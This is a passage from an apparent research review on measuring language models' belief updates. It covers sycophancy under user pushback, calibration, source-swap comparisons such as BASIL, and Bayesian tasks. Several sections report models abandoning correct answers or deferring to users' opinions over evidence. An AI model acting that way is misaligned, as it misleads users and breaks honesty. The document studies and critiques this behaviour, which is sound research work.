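The choice of measure also affects conclusions about calibration. In the trivia test by Zhang, Li and colleagues described earlier, persuasion raised Qwen2.5 7B's calibration error for stated confidence from 44 to 58 points. In Tran's test of the same model on questions from the same collection, this error fell from 50 to 38 points. But the model's average confidence remained about 30 points below its accuracy, so the drop wasn't a real improvement. Differences in prompts seem the most likely explanation for the conflict, and they make it hard to draw any general conclusion about calibration after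 pushback.

Persuasion also harms calibration more in some models than in others. Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the words in a model's answer as a measure of its confidence, and tested this on three sets of questions. After a persuasive message, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error rose by 11 to 20 points and Gemma 2 9B's by 4 to 6. When they instead trained a small network to estimate confidence from each model's internal activity, the error after persuasion stayed below 10 points in every case.

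That network might give a movement test better readings, but good calibration at each turn doesn't show that the changes between turns are justified. Zhang and colleagues also sent a persuasive message in every conversation and measured confidence in the model's current answer, so their results can't be used for a movement test either.

### Whether models defend their most confident answers

If an objection is equally strong evidence whatever the model's confidence, a model that updates by Bayes' rule should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this in seven models. They measured each model's confidence in an answer, told the model that the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether the model kept it. Their score is 1 if the model always keeps confident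 answers more often and −1 if it always keeps them less often.

GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when its confidence was measured by repeated sampling, but 0.04 when measured by token probabilities. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities, so it gave way more readily when it appeared more confident.

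A high score doesn't show that a model gives objections the right weight, because a model that abandons every answer below 95% confidence and keeps the rest would also score well. Pal and colleagues didn't measure confidence after the challenge, so their data can't be used for a movement test.

Another of their experiments suits the test much better, although it involves no pushback, because the proposition stays fixed and the evidence comes from real patients instead of a script. Models estimated whether a person had diabetes from some of their medical measurements, and again after seeing the rest. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, which suggests that those models handled the extra evidence badly.

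More recent models also tend to yield to users' objections where they are least certain. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 240 short moral dilemmas. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. To measure certainty, they asked each question 21 times beforehand.

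Across ten models analysed together, a mildly confident opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's first responses had been divided than when they had been unanimous. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion changed answers 92 points more often than the control did on the ten most divided dilemmas, and 18 points more often on unanimous ones. A Bayesian would also show some difference between divided and unanimous dilemmas, because weak evidence can reverse a belief of 55% but not one of 95%. The 18-point effect is more worrying, although unanimity across 21 answers doesn't prove certainty. A model that gave the other answer 10% of the time would still give 21 identical answers in about one case in nine.

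The share of Huang and Zhang's replays that keep the original verdict could measure the model's belief, once corrected for sampling noise. Comparing that share with and without the objection would show how far the belief moved, which a count of changed answers does not. A larger obstacle than sampling noise is that moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so an experimenter can't make the user object more often when the model is wrong. Huang and Zhang also tested arithmetic questions, which have known answers and would allow a fair test.

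### Giving way and accepting corrections

In a separate experiment from the one with peers, Jawaid and colleagues had a user dispute the models' answers. The user named a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong, or just expressed doubt. The table shows results for six of the ten models, minus the changes that occurred when the user only asked for a final answer.

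| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 points | 15 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 points | 28 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 points | 35 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 points | 58 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65 points | 58 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66 points | 53 points |

A model that reassessed the image independently should change far more wrong answers than right ones. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come closest to this pattern in relative terms, though they kept their answers after most valid corrections. Opus 5, Luna and Sonnet 5 changed their answers about as often whether the user was right or wrong, which suggests that their answers depended more on the disagreement than on the image. The comparison is rough because the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder. The experiment recorded confidence only after the challenge, so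 a belief-movement test has no starting value to compare it with.

A model's ranking can change completely with the task. Claude Opus 5 abandoned many right answers about images, but in Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas it didn't move at all under the two objections they compared most closely. The wording of the objection also matters. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt without taking a side. Across ten models, susceptibility to opposing opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to doubt alone.

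The effect of a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", varies widely between studies. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), that question changed only 4% to 11% of answers, while a false counterclaim changed 15% to 34%. In an earlier experiment, which Gupta and colleagues cite, the same question changed 46% of answers on average. In Tran's tests, Qwen2.5 7B responded to "I think that's wrong" by abandoning 71 of its 119 right answers but correcting only 12 of its 81 wrong ones.

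*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when pushback improves accuracy. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, pushback helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k). In Tran's figures, c is 0.15 and k is 0.60, so pushback would help only if initial accuracy were below 20%. The model's initial accuracy was about 60%, and it fell to 30% after pushback.

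*Room to Reconsider* sends the same uninformative challenge after right and wrong answers, lets the model reply freely, and then reads its final answer from the probabilities of the four options. A researcher could use those probabilities to track every option. A movement test would also need the same probabilities from before the challenge, and copies of each conversation with a neutral reply in place of the challenge.

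### Repeated pressure

Longer conversations would give a movement test more steps to measure, but the benchmarks that apply repeated pressure mostly record answers. *TRUTH DECAY*, the four-turn benchmark mentioned earlier, reports the rate of changed answers at each turn. According to Gupta and colleagues, SYCON-Bench counts the rounds of pushback before a model concedes.

Counting the rounds before a model concedes leaves out how its beliefs changed along the way. Suppose two models start at 90% confidence and both concede after the third objection. One model's confidence falls from 90% to 80%, 65% and then 45%, while the other's stays at 90% for two objections and then drops to 45%. Both score three rounds, but excess movement is 0.23 for the gradual decline and 0.36 for the sudden drop. Neither figure alone would show a fault, because the user always objects. A benchmark could test for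 one if it recorded these probabilities and added matching conversations with neutral replies.

Repeating a challenge also doesn't necessarily make a model change its answer. Tran kept asking Qwen2.5 7B to answer again, telling it each time to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Of the 81 answers that were still wrong after the first such request, only three were right by the tenth turn. When the user instead named the right answer at the third turn, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

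## Telling deference to the user from response to evidence

A model can fail the movement test without being especially deferential to its user. It may give too much weight to every message, whether from a user, a web page or another model. Its excess movement after a user's objection would then look the same as that of a model that overreacts only to users. In the latitude experiment, for example, Gemma 3 12B gave far too much weight to disagreement from another language model, although no user had expressed a view.

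The two faults need different remedies. Training a model to resist pressure from users won't help much if a bad web page sways it just as easily. To tell the faults apart, a researcher has to keep the content of a message the same and change its source. If the model's belief moves further when the message comes from the user than when it comes from an equally well-informed source, the extra movement is deference to the user.

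### Comparing sources with BASIL

Atwell and colleagues built BASIL around this comparison. They start by asking a model for several probabilities about an outcome and a piece of evidence. Suppose the outcome is that two people reach a deal, and the evidence is that both are willing to compromise. The model might give a prior probability of 40% for a deal, and a probability that both are willing to compromise of 60% if they reach a deal and 20% if they don't. Bayes' rule then implies a posterior, the probability of a deal given the evidence, of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%.

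The researchers compare this figure with the posterior the model itself states, which they ask for in three ways. The answers below are invented.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | Model's answer | Log odds | Gap from 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Both people are willing to compromise | 70% | 0.85 | 3 points |
| Third party | Emma believes there will be a deal because both are willing to compromise | 75% | 1.10 | 8 points |
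| User | I believe there will be a deal because both are willing to compromise | 85% | 1.73 | 18 points |

BASIL's first measure is the change in log odds from one condition to the next. Here, adding Emma's opinion raises the log odds by 0.25, which accounts for any information an opinion carries. Replacing "Emma believes" with "I believe" raises them by another 0.64, which is the part due to the user. The second measure is whether Bayesian error grows. This error is the root-mean-square gap between the model's stated posteriors and those implied by its own numbers.

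Atwell and colleagues tested six models on three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable. For the social acceptability task, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place. Another language model wrote the evidence for the other two tasks, and human annotators rated 77% of the conversation evidence and 92% of the moral evidence as good.

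| Model | Third party's opinion added (log odds) | User in place of third party (log odds) | Error with no opinion (points) | Change in error with user's opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 31 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 29 | +3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 45 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 26 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 20 | −1.2 |
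| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 27 | +0.4 |

All six models moved significantly further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. This difference would raise a belief of 50% to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only to about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A study of GPT-4o mini without the third-party condition would have attributed a shift of 0.40 to the user, although four-fifths of that shift also appeared when the opinion came from a third party.

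The column for the third party's opinion is harder to interpret, because adding an opinion also changes how the prompt presents the evidence. With no opinion, the model is told to suppose that the evidence is true, while in the other conditions the evidence is only a reason that someone gives. This could explain why a third party's opinion slightly lowered the Llama models' beliefs. Comparing the third party with the user avoids this problem, since only the speaker changes.

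The third party may still be an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it. The third-party condition would then already include some deference to the user, and the measured user effect would be too small.

#### Why Bayesian error can fall

Moving towards the user significantly increased Bayesian error only in the two Llama models. In Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the error fell slightly. To explain this, Atwell and colleagues split the answers by whether the model had moved too far or too little on the evidence alone. Following the user raised the error by 3 to 21 points when the model had already moved too far, and lowered it by 9 to 36 points when it had moved too little. They describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason, since deference happened to offset the model's insufficient response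 to the evidence.

The split illustrates how two faults can cancel out, but it is a weak test because it includes only answers that moved towards the user's view. An answer that was already too high must get worse when it rises, and one that was too low must get better unless it overshoots by a lot.

Because the Bayesian posterior depends only on the evidence, the error measure also counts any response to the user's opinion as a departure from the correct answer. This is hard to reconcile with Atwell and colleagues' view that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. The log-odds measure allows a model to give the user's opinion as much weight as a stranger's.

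#### Calibration and training

In one of two attempts to reduce the errors, Atwell and colleagues used known outcomes to calibrate the model's priors to how often such outcomes occurred. Adjusting only the priors increased Bayesian error, because the stated posteriors no longer fitted them. Multiplying each posterior's odds by the same factor as its prior's odds reduced the error, whether or not the user had given an opinion.

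However, this calibration can't reduce sycophancy, because it multiplies the odds in the user and third-party conditions by the same factor. The difference in log odds between them doesn't change, so the measured effects hardly changed.

The other approach was to train Llama 3.2 1B on answers that fitted Bayes' rule. In BayesSFT, the researchers trained the model to give its 600 most consistent posteriors whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. In BayesDPO, they trained it to prefer the more consistent answer in each pair. Both methods reduced Bayesian error significantly.

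The measured effect on sycophancy depends on the comparison. BayesSFT cut the difference between the effects of the user's opinion and a third party's from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The model had mostly stopped distinguishing between the user and a third party. BayesDPO left a larger difference, 0.41, but a slightly smaller total effect, 0.70. When the researchers sampled each answer five times, BayesSFT raised the total effect from 0.51 to 0.77.

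#### BASIL and the movement test

BASIL and the movement test both use Bayes' rule as the standard and treat reported probabilities as beliefs, and neither requires a known right answer. Random errors in the reported probabilities raise BASIL's measure, Bayesian error, as well as the movement test's measure, excess movement.

BASIL also relies on the model's estimates of how likely the evidence is, and these can be poor. About 6% of the Bayesian posteriors were undefined because the model's estimates in effect gave the evidence zero probability, and about 17% put all the probability on one side. But BASIL can assess a single update, and it doesn't need evidence to arrive at realistic rates. The movement test would not be a fair test on BASIL's questions, because the researchers usually chose evidence that favoured the outcome.

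BASIL and the movement test can also disagree about the same model. Suppose a model believes that users object ten times as often to wrong answers as to right ones, and it updates accordingly. If BASIL were applied with a user's objection as the evidence, it would rate the model as consistent. But if real users object to right answers almost as often as to wrong ones, the movement test would show that the model overreacts.

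### Whether deference is a side effect of using context

Shapira and colleagues doubt that deference has much to do with pleasing the user. They see it as a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers using information in the conversation. To test this, they gave multiple-choice questions to two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna, and to Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They added a claim that one wrong option, the one another model found most plausible, was right. They attributed the claim to the user, an unqualified third party, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

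The models followed experts, reference works and tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Lookup results were especially persuasive, and most models responded almost as strongly when the user merely reported them. But models followed the user more often than an unqualified third party, as BASIL also found. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the user has some special influence, but less than the apparent quality of the evidence.

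One experiment tested whether the models were trying to please someone who would read the answer. The prompt told the model either that the user would see its reply and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. A separate task checked that the models could use this information by making the best choice depend on who received the reply.

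This counts against a deliberate attempt to win approval, but training that rewarded agreement could have instilled a habit that persists when nobody is watching. In both versions, the model was also told that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have reduced any approval-seeking.

#### The cost of reducing deference

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models adopted the same kind of suggestion from a user and from a credible source. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong.

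| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

The rates at which Sonnet 5 adopted suggestions from users and from credible sources differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for Opus 5. Opus 5's low rates for both may only mean that it was more confident in its own answers. To allow for this, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with and without instructions to be less agreeable. With the instructions, models adopted fewer suggestions from both users and sources, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87.

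They looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 weights (numerical settings learned in training) that seemed to support it, and set them to zero. That is about one weight in ten million. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama then gave way to the user 38% of the time instead of 57%, and Qwen 29% instead of 51%. General abilities changed little, and zeroing similar weights chosen at random had almost no effect on sycophancy.

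The same change also made both models less responsive to good corrections. The table shows how much a claim raised the log odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, weights removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

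In Llama, the useful response fell by more than half and the harmful one by about a third. The result was better in Qwen, where the useful response fell by a quarter and the harmful one by more than two-fifths. So the trade-off can differ between models even when the method is the same.

When the researchers searched for weights that support updating from reliable sources, 30% to 39% of those they found were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, while a search based on factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some weights but also to rely on many separate ones.

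Sycophancy may have more than one mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a stated opinion and a contentless challenge such as "Are you sure?" work through different attention heads, which are components that pass information between words. Switching off the heads that respond to opinions substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But accuracy is a weaker check than the one Shapira and colleagues used, because a model can answer well and still refuse every correction.

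Keeping a record of the evidence is a less invasive way to separate pressure from evidence. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that it can check whether the reply contains anything new. The record might also make the agent stick to its first answer, as the Gemma models did when they could see their own first answers.

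Shapira and colleagues conclude that developers must first decide how much weight a user's claim deserves. Plainly false claims and reliable corrections are easy cases, but most real messages lie somewhere in between. The right response to a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the model's role and the stakes. Developers who train against sycophancy without making that decision risk making the model less responsive to everything.

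### How much a bare opinion is worth

Others think deference is easy to tell from response to evidence when a user offers only an opinion. *SWAY* (2026) measures whether reversing the user's stance also reverses the model's agreement. On its account, a model that revises an answer because the user sounds certain, when the user has added no new content, is responding to social pressure. For the questions they selected, Botas and colleagues likewise count any such response as pandering.

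The best case for this view depends on how much an opinion adds to what the model already knows, not on opinions being worthless in general. Take one of Botas and colleagues' propositions, that daily social media use raises adolescent anxiety and depression scores by more than a certain amount. A model has learned from many studies of the subject and from thousands of people's opinions about it. An anonymous user probably formed her view from some of the same material, so treating her opinion as new evidence would count that material twice.

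In Huang's figures, real users objected to right answers almost as often as to wrong ones, which suggests that their objections are weak evidence of error. An objection should therefore divide the odds that the answer is right by only about 1.26.

Deference can also mislead the user even when her opinion is good evidence, because she already has that evidence. Suppose she is 80% sure of something and asks a model for a second opinion. The model's own information is evenly balanced, but it defers to her and reports 80%. If she treats that as independent support, her odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and her confidence to 94%, although she has learned nothing. An estimate based only on the model's own information would have served her better.

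The argument is weaker when the user may know something that the model doesn't. A bare "no, it's the other one" deserves a lot of weight if the question is which of two files she edited yesterday. Even on general questions, the user's choice of answer can be evidence. Suppose she gets 60% of four-option questions right and spreads her errors evenly. She is then 4.5 times as likely to choose a given option when it is right as when it is wrong. A model that was 50% sure of its own answer and gave hers 20% should raise hers to 53% and switch.

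That calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's uncertainty. If she picks a wrong answer that tempts many people, her choice is much weaker evidence. Shapira and colleagues deliberately used tempting wrong answers, so a model given this information should have given the user's choice less weight than in the example.

The disagreement matters more for some models than for others. The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed log odds on the user's, so a score of 20 means the model's log odds move about a fifth as far as the user's. The table shows how much some of the leading models of August 2026 multiply their odds when the user sounds 90% sure instead of undecided.

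| Model | Score in conversation | Odds multiplied by | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1.02 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 1.17 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 1.42 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 1.85 | 70 |

If a user's confident opinion were as strong evidence as an objection in Huang's data, a score of about 11 would be justified. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.2 would then be pandering by both the strict and the looser standard, and GPT-5.6 Sol only by the strict one. This is a rough guide because Huang's users were replying to an assistant that had disagreed with them.

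The last column gives scores for prompts in which the user assigns a task that takes a claim for granted, such as writing a public notice based on an exaggerated statistic. All four scores exceed 11, so the choice of standard matters less on these prompts. Botas and colleagues included only tasks where it seemed important for the user to have accurate information.

They acknowledge that a model with rigid beliefs would score well against a standard of zero, because the test never includes a good reason to change them.

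### Adding a source swap to the movement test

A movement test can both compare sources and check for rigidity. For example, a researcher could adapt the earlier protocol, in which a model is 80% sure of its answers and a simulated user objects to 60% of wrong ones and 30% of right ones. The researcher would run every conversation in three versions, with the objection coming from the user ("I don't think that's right"), a third party ("Emma doesn't think that's right") or a document ("The review note disputes this answer"). Neutral replies would change source in the same way.

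The prompt would give the same objection rates for all three sources, so a Bayesian should treat them alike. The table shows the calculated excess movement for four imaginary models. "Caving" again means dropping to 40% after an objection and otherwise behaving like a Bayesian.

| Model | All replies: user | All replies: other sources | Objections only: user | Objections only: other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
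| Bayesian | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Caves to every source | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Caves only to the user | 0.058 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Caves to the user, ignores other sources | 0.058 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The ordinary movement test, run only with a user, would give the last three models the same result. The source swap identifies the model that gives in to everyone. Looking at objections separately also identifies the model that ignores Emma and the document, which would otherwise seem to respond rationally to them.

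Analysing only the objections made a Bayesian look biased in the earlier test, but it is safe when comparing sources, because every version contains the same objection. If r is the reading before the message, and r_user and r_other are the readings after it, the difference in excess movement is

(2r − 1)(r_other − r_user).

This difference is zero on average for any model that responds to both sources the same way, even if the script makes them object every time. Existing benchmarks could therefore add a source swap without changing how often the user objects. They would still need realistic objection rates to tell whether a model responds too much or too little to each source.

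The difference also avoids the false excess that measurement noise creates, because it includes the first reading only once. All versions must share the same first reading, taken before the conversation is copied.

A model might reasonably doubt that a textbook would contradict 30% of right answers, so the document should be something less authoritative, such as notes from an automatic checker. A user who passes on Emma's objection may also seem to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researcher could have a tool deliver both Emma's comments and the document. The researcher could also remove the source labels, as *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes for debates between models, where an agent may favour an answer because it is its own or a peer's. Comments without a named source would show how the model responds to the content alone.

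If the prompt left out the objection rates, a model might move further when the user objects than when a third party does because it assumes that users know more, an assumption that could be true. That explanation is much less plausible if the model still moves further for the user when the prompt gives identical rates for both.

BASIL's results suggest how large the difference might be. Suppose a model responds to Emma like a Bayesian, and its belief drops from 80% to 67% when she objects. With Llama 3.2 1B's user effect, its belief would drop to 38% when the user objects, and excess movement would be 0.17 higher than with Emma. With GPT-4o mini's effect, its belief would drop to 65%, and excess movement would be 0.01 higher. If the researcher measured each belief from 20 samples, she would need a handful of objections to detect the first difference and about 600 to detect the second.

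## How models update on accumulating evidence

A model that gives way to users may simply give too much weight to everything it reads. Researchers can check this by giving it evidence, such as experimental results, coin flips or news reports, instead of opinions. They have found that models overreact in some tasks and underreact in others, and the way researchers measured belief may explain part of the difference.

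### Choosing experiments over ten rounds

Akke and colleagues had language models choose which experiments to run when they could run only a small number. In one task, the model looks for the best conditions for a reaction among 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands, 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. It picks five combinations in each of ten rounds and sees how well they worked before picking the next five. Other tasks involved proteins, short peptides, materials for solar cells and metal catalysts. Other scientists had already run most of the possible experiments, so the researchers could look up the results.

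They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model saw the tasks in three versions:

- The default version names the chemicals and usually lists their properties, so the model can use what it has read about them.
- The alias version keeps the properties but replaces most names with labels such as "ligand_1".
- The blind version hides the fact that the task is about chemistry. The options have names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", and the model has to optimise an unknown function.

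The experimental results are the same in all three versions, which makes it possible to see how much prior knowledge matters.

The researchers also inferred beliefs from the model's choices. They took the share of experiments that used each option and moved those shares partway towards an even spread. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the beliefs a judge model read from the reasoning.

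In all three versions, average excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative at every step, even after the correction for measurement noise. Both results suggest overreaction. The pattern was similar in all five models and all six datasets in the belief analysis, and the beliefs inferred from choices gave the same result. The researchers left out the metal catalysts because the judge couldn't measure beliefs about mixtures reliably.

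Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. The first results may be the most informative, so a large first movement isn't a fault in itself. But Akke and colleagues describe the later updates as better calibrated, and suggest that the first results overwrite most of what the model believed before.

#### Overreaction or a poor starting belief

Neither test shows whether a model overwrites its earlier beliefs because it gives new results too much weight or because it gives its prior too little. The model may also weigh the results correctly but start out too confident, and the results then correct that overconfidence.

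Before the first results arrive, a model in the blind version has no reason to prefer "birch" to any other tree, so its beliefs should be evenly spread. An update that starts from an even spread of probabilities has no excess movement, wherever the beliefs go next. A positive excess on the first update therefore means that the measured beliefs were uneven. Either the model had groundless hunches, or the measurement counted a decision to test an option as a belief that it was the best one. In both cases, the measured starting beliefs contributed to the apparent overreaction.

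Beliefs inferred from choices are especially open to this mistake. One of the reactions has four ligands and five experiments per round. If a model uses ligand A in all five, the researchers' formula gives A a probability of 67% and each of the others 11%. If the model then uses ligand B in all five, A and B swap probabilities, and excess movement is 0.62. A sensible chemist might do this just to compare the two ligands. The judge's estimates seem less vulnerable, because in 35% of batches the judge gave its highest probability to an option the model hadn't chosen.

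Akke and colleagues reported overconfidence in the measured beliefs, which would support the idea of a poor starting point, but their calibration scores are weak evidence for it. They compared the probability that an option was the best with whether it was in the top third. For a choice of 20 amino acids, the probabilities average 5%, while about a third of the options count as good. Giving every amino acid 5% would produce a Brier score of about 0.30, roughly what all five models scored, so the models could have scored this poorly without being overconfident.

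#### Staying close to earlier experiments

Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to rely on results already in the prompt. Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning, but the models chose experiments very similar to those they had already tried. When the researchers removed the table of past results and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models chose more informative experiments.

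This shows that the table affects which experiments models choose, but not that it causes overreaction, because the belief analysis covered only runs with the table and without the tool. Measuring excess movement in both conditions could test that explanation.

Context-stickiness might also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. In a study that Akke and colleagues discuss, models performed no worse when experimenters shuffled the results among the experiments, which seemed to show that the models ignored the results. Akke and colleagues suggest that the models may have been responding to which experiments were in the prompt, and shuffling doesn't change that.

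Some prior beliefs did persist, as GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided one ligand that was the best choice, with or without reasoning or tools. This persistence is hard to detect with a movement test because a model that never tries the ligand never gets the results that would contradict its belief, so the belief is unlikely to move.

### Why reasoning alone seemed to produce entrenchment

He and colleagues found the opposite when models reasoned without new data. The models' beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned. To explain the difference, Akke and colleagues propose that a model with rich background knowledge becomes more entrenched in its beliefs without new data but overreacts after only a few noisy results.

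The three versions of the task support part of this explanation. Models overreacted about as much with background knowledge as without it, so strong prior knowledge evidently doesn't prevent overreaction once they see results. But every version gave models the results, so the experiment can't show that the same models would have become entrenched without them.

He and colleagues tested older models and tracked changes between steps of a single piece of reasoning, whereas Akke and colleagues tracked changes between rounds. The judge's hindsight, described earlier, may also have exaggerated the entrenchment that He and colleagues found.

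Another possible explanation is that the prompts differed in whether they included the model's earlier reasoning. In the chemistry tasks, each prompt contained the earlier results but apparently not the earlier reasoning, so the model had to form its beliefs again from the table each time, with no previous opinion to stick to. In the study by He and colleagues, the earlier steps stayed in the prompt. The latitude experiment described earlier suggests that this could matter a lot, since the Gemma models overreacted to advice when their first answer was hidden but looked entrenched when it was visible.

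These explanations would be fairly easy to separate by running the chemistry tasks with and without new results in each round, and with and without the model's previous reasoning in the prompt. If new data prevents entrenchment, entrenchment should appear only when there are no new results. If seeing earlier reasoning causes it, it should appear even when results keep arriving.

### Tasks with a known Bayesian answer

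The tests used by Akke and colleagues can show that beliefs move too much on average, but not what the model should have believed at each point. In simpler tasks, researchers can calculate the correct belief exactly.

#### Coins and film ratings

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, a model sees 100 flips of a possibly biased coin, one at a time, and predicts the next flip after each. A Bayesian who starts with no view about the bias gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). For example, after 15 heads in 20 flips, the probability is 16/22, or 73%.

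The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models detect the bias better but can overreact to it.

The way belief was measured may exaggerate the overreaction. The model had to predict the next flip with a single letter, and its belief was measured as the probability it gave the letter for heads. But a model that thinks heads is 73% likely should predict heads every time, since that is the best single guess. A larger model may therefore give heads a probability near 100% because it is better at choosing an answer, not because it thinks the coin almost always lands heads. Asking for the coin's bias as a percentage would avoid this problem.

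In another task, the model sees 50 ratings that one user gave to anonymous films. It must infer which of four types the user belongs to and predict the user's rating of another film. The table shows how far the model's probabilities were from a Bayesian's, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make them match.

| Model | Gap for the type of user | Gap for the next rating |
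|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61% | 28% |
| Qwen 3B | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 62% | 40% |
| Qwen 14B | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen 32B | 47% | 66% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 53% |

The largest models were the best at identifying the type of user but among the furthest from the Bayesian when predicting a rating. Samanta and colleagues think the models fail to use what they have inferred. The multiple-choice format may be partly responsible here too. If the Bayesian gives four stars a probability of 45% and a model gives it 100%, the gap is 55 percentage points, even though four stars may be the best guess. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the Bayesian was given the spread of each type's ratings, while the models were given only the averages.

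#### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, test models' belief updates against the models' own estimates instead of an outside standard. In an invented example, a model has to judge whether someone lives in Norway or Egypt, and then reads that the person shovelled snow this morning. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to that sentence for a Norwegian and for an Egyptian, and divide one by the other to get the model's own likelihood ratio. They then compare this ratio with how far the sentence shifts the model's odds between the two countries.

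The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the log likelihood ratio and the resulting change in log odds. It shows whether stronger evidence produces larger updates, but not whether the updates are the right size. A model that always made half the correct update would have a perfect coefficient of 1. The slope of the relationship measures the size of the updates, and it should also be 1.

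The table gives results for a larger model from each family the researchers tested. The last column, calculated from the slope, shows the factor by which evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would multiply the odds.

| Model | Coefficient | Slope | Odds multiplied by (Bayesian: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Pythia, 12B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Falcon 3, 10B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
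| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 3.0 |

The coefficient rose steadily with model size, but every model appeared to underreact to the evidence. The models had been trained only to predict text, so the results may not apply to chatbots, which are further trained as assistants.

Part of the apparent underreaction may also come from measurement error. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so it is only a rough measure of the strength of the evidence. Random error in the measured log likelihood ratios pulls the slope towards zero. If half of their variance were error, even a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 0.5. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence sentences were less probable, which would make sense if improbable sentences give noisier estimates, but they leave the cause open.

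#### Poker and repeated games

Poker players can learn about an opponent's hand from which cards remain and how the opponent bets. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 beliefs reported by Llama 3.1 70B with two Bayesian calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also used the bets. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the bets.

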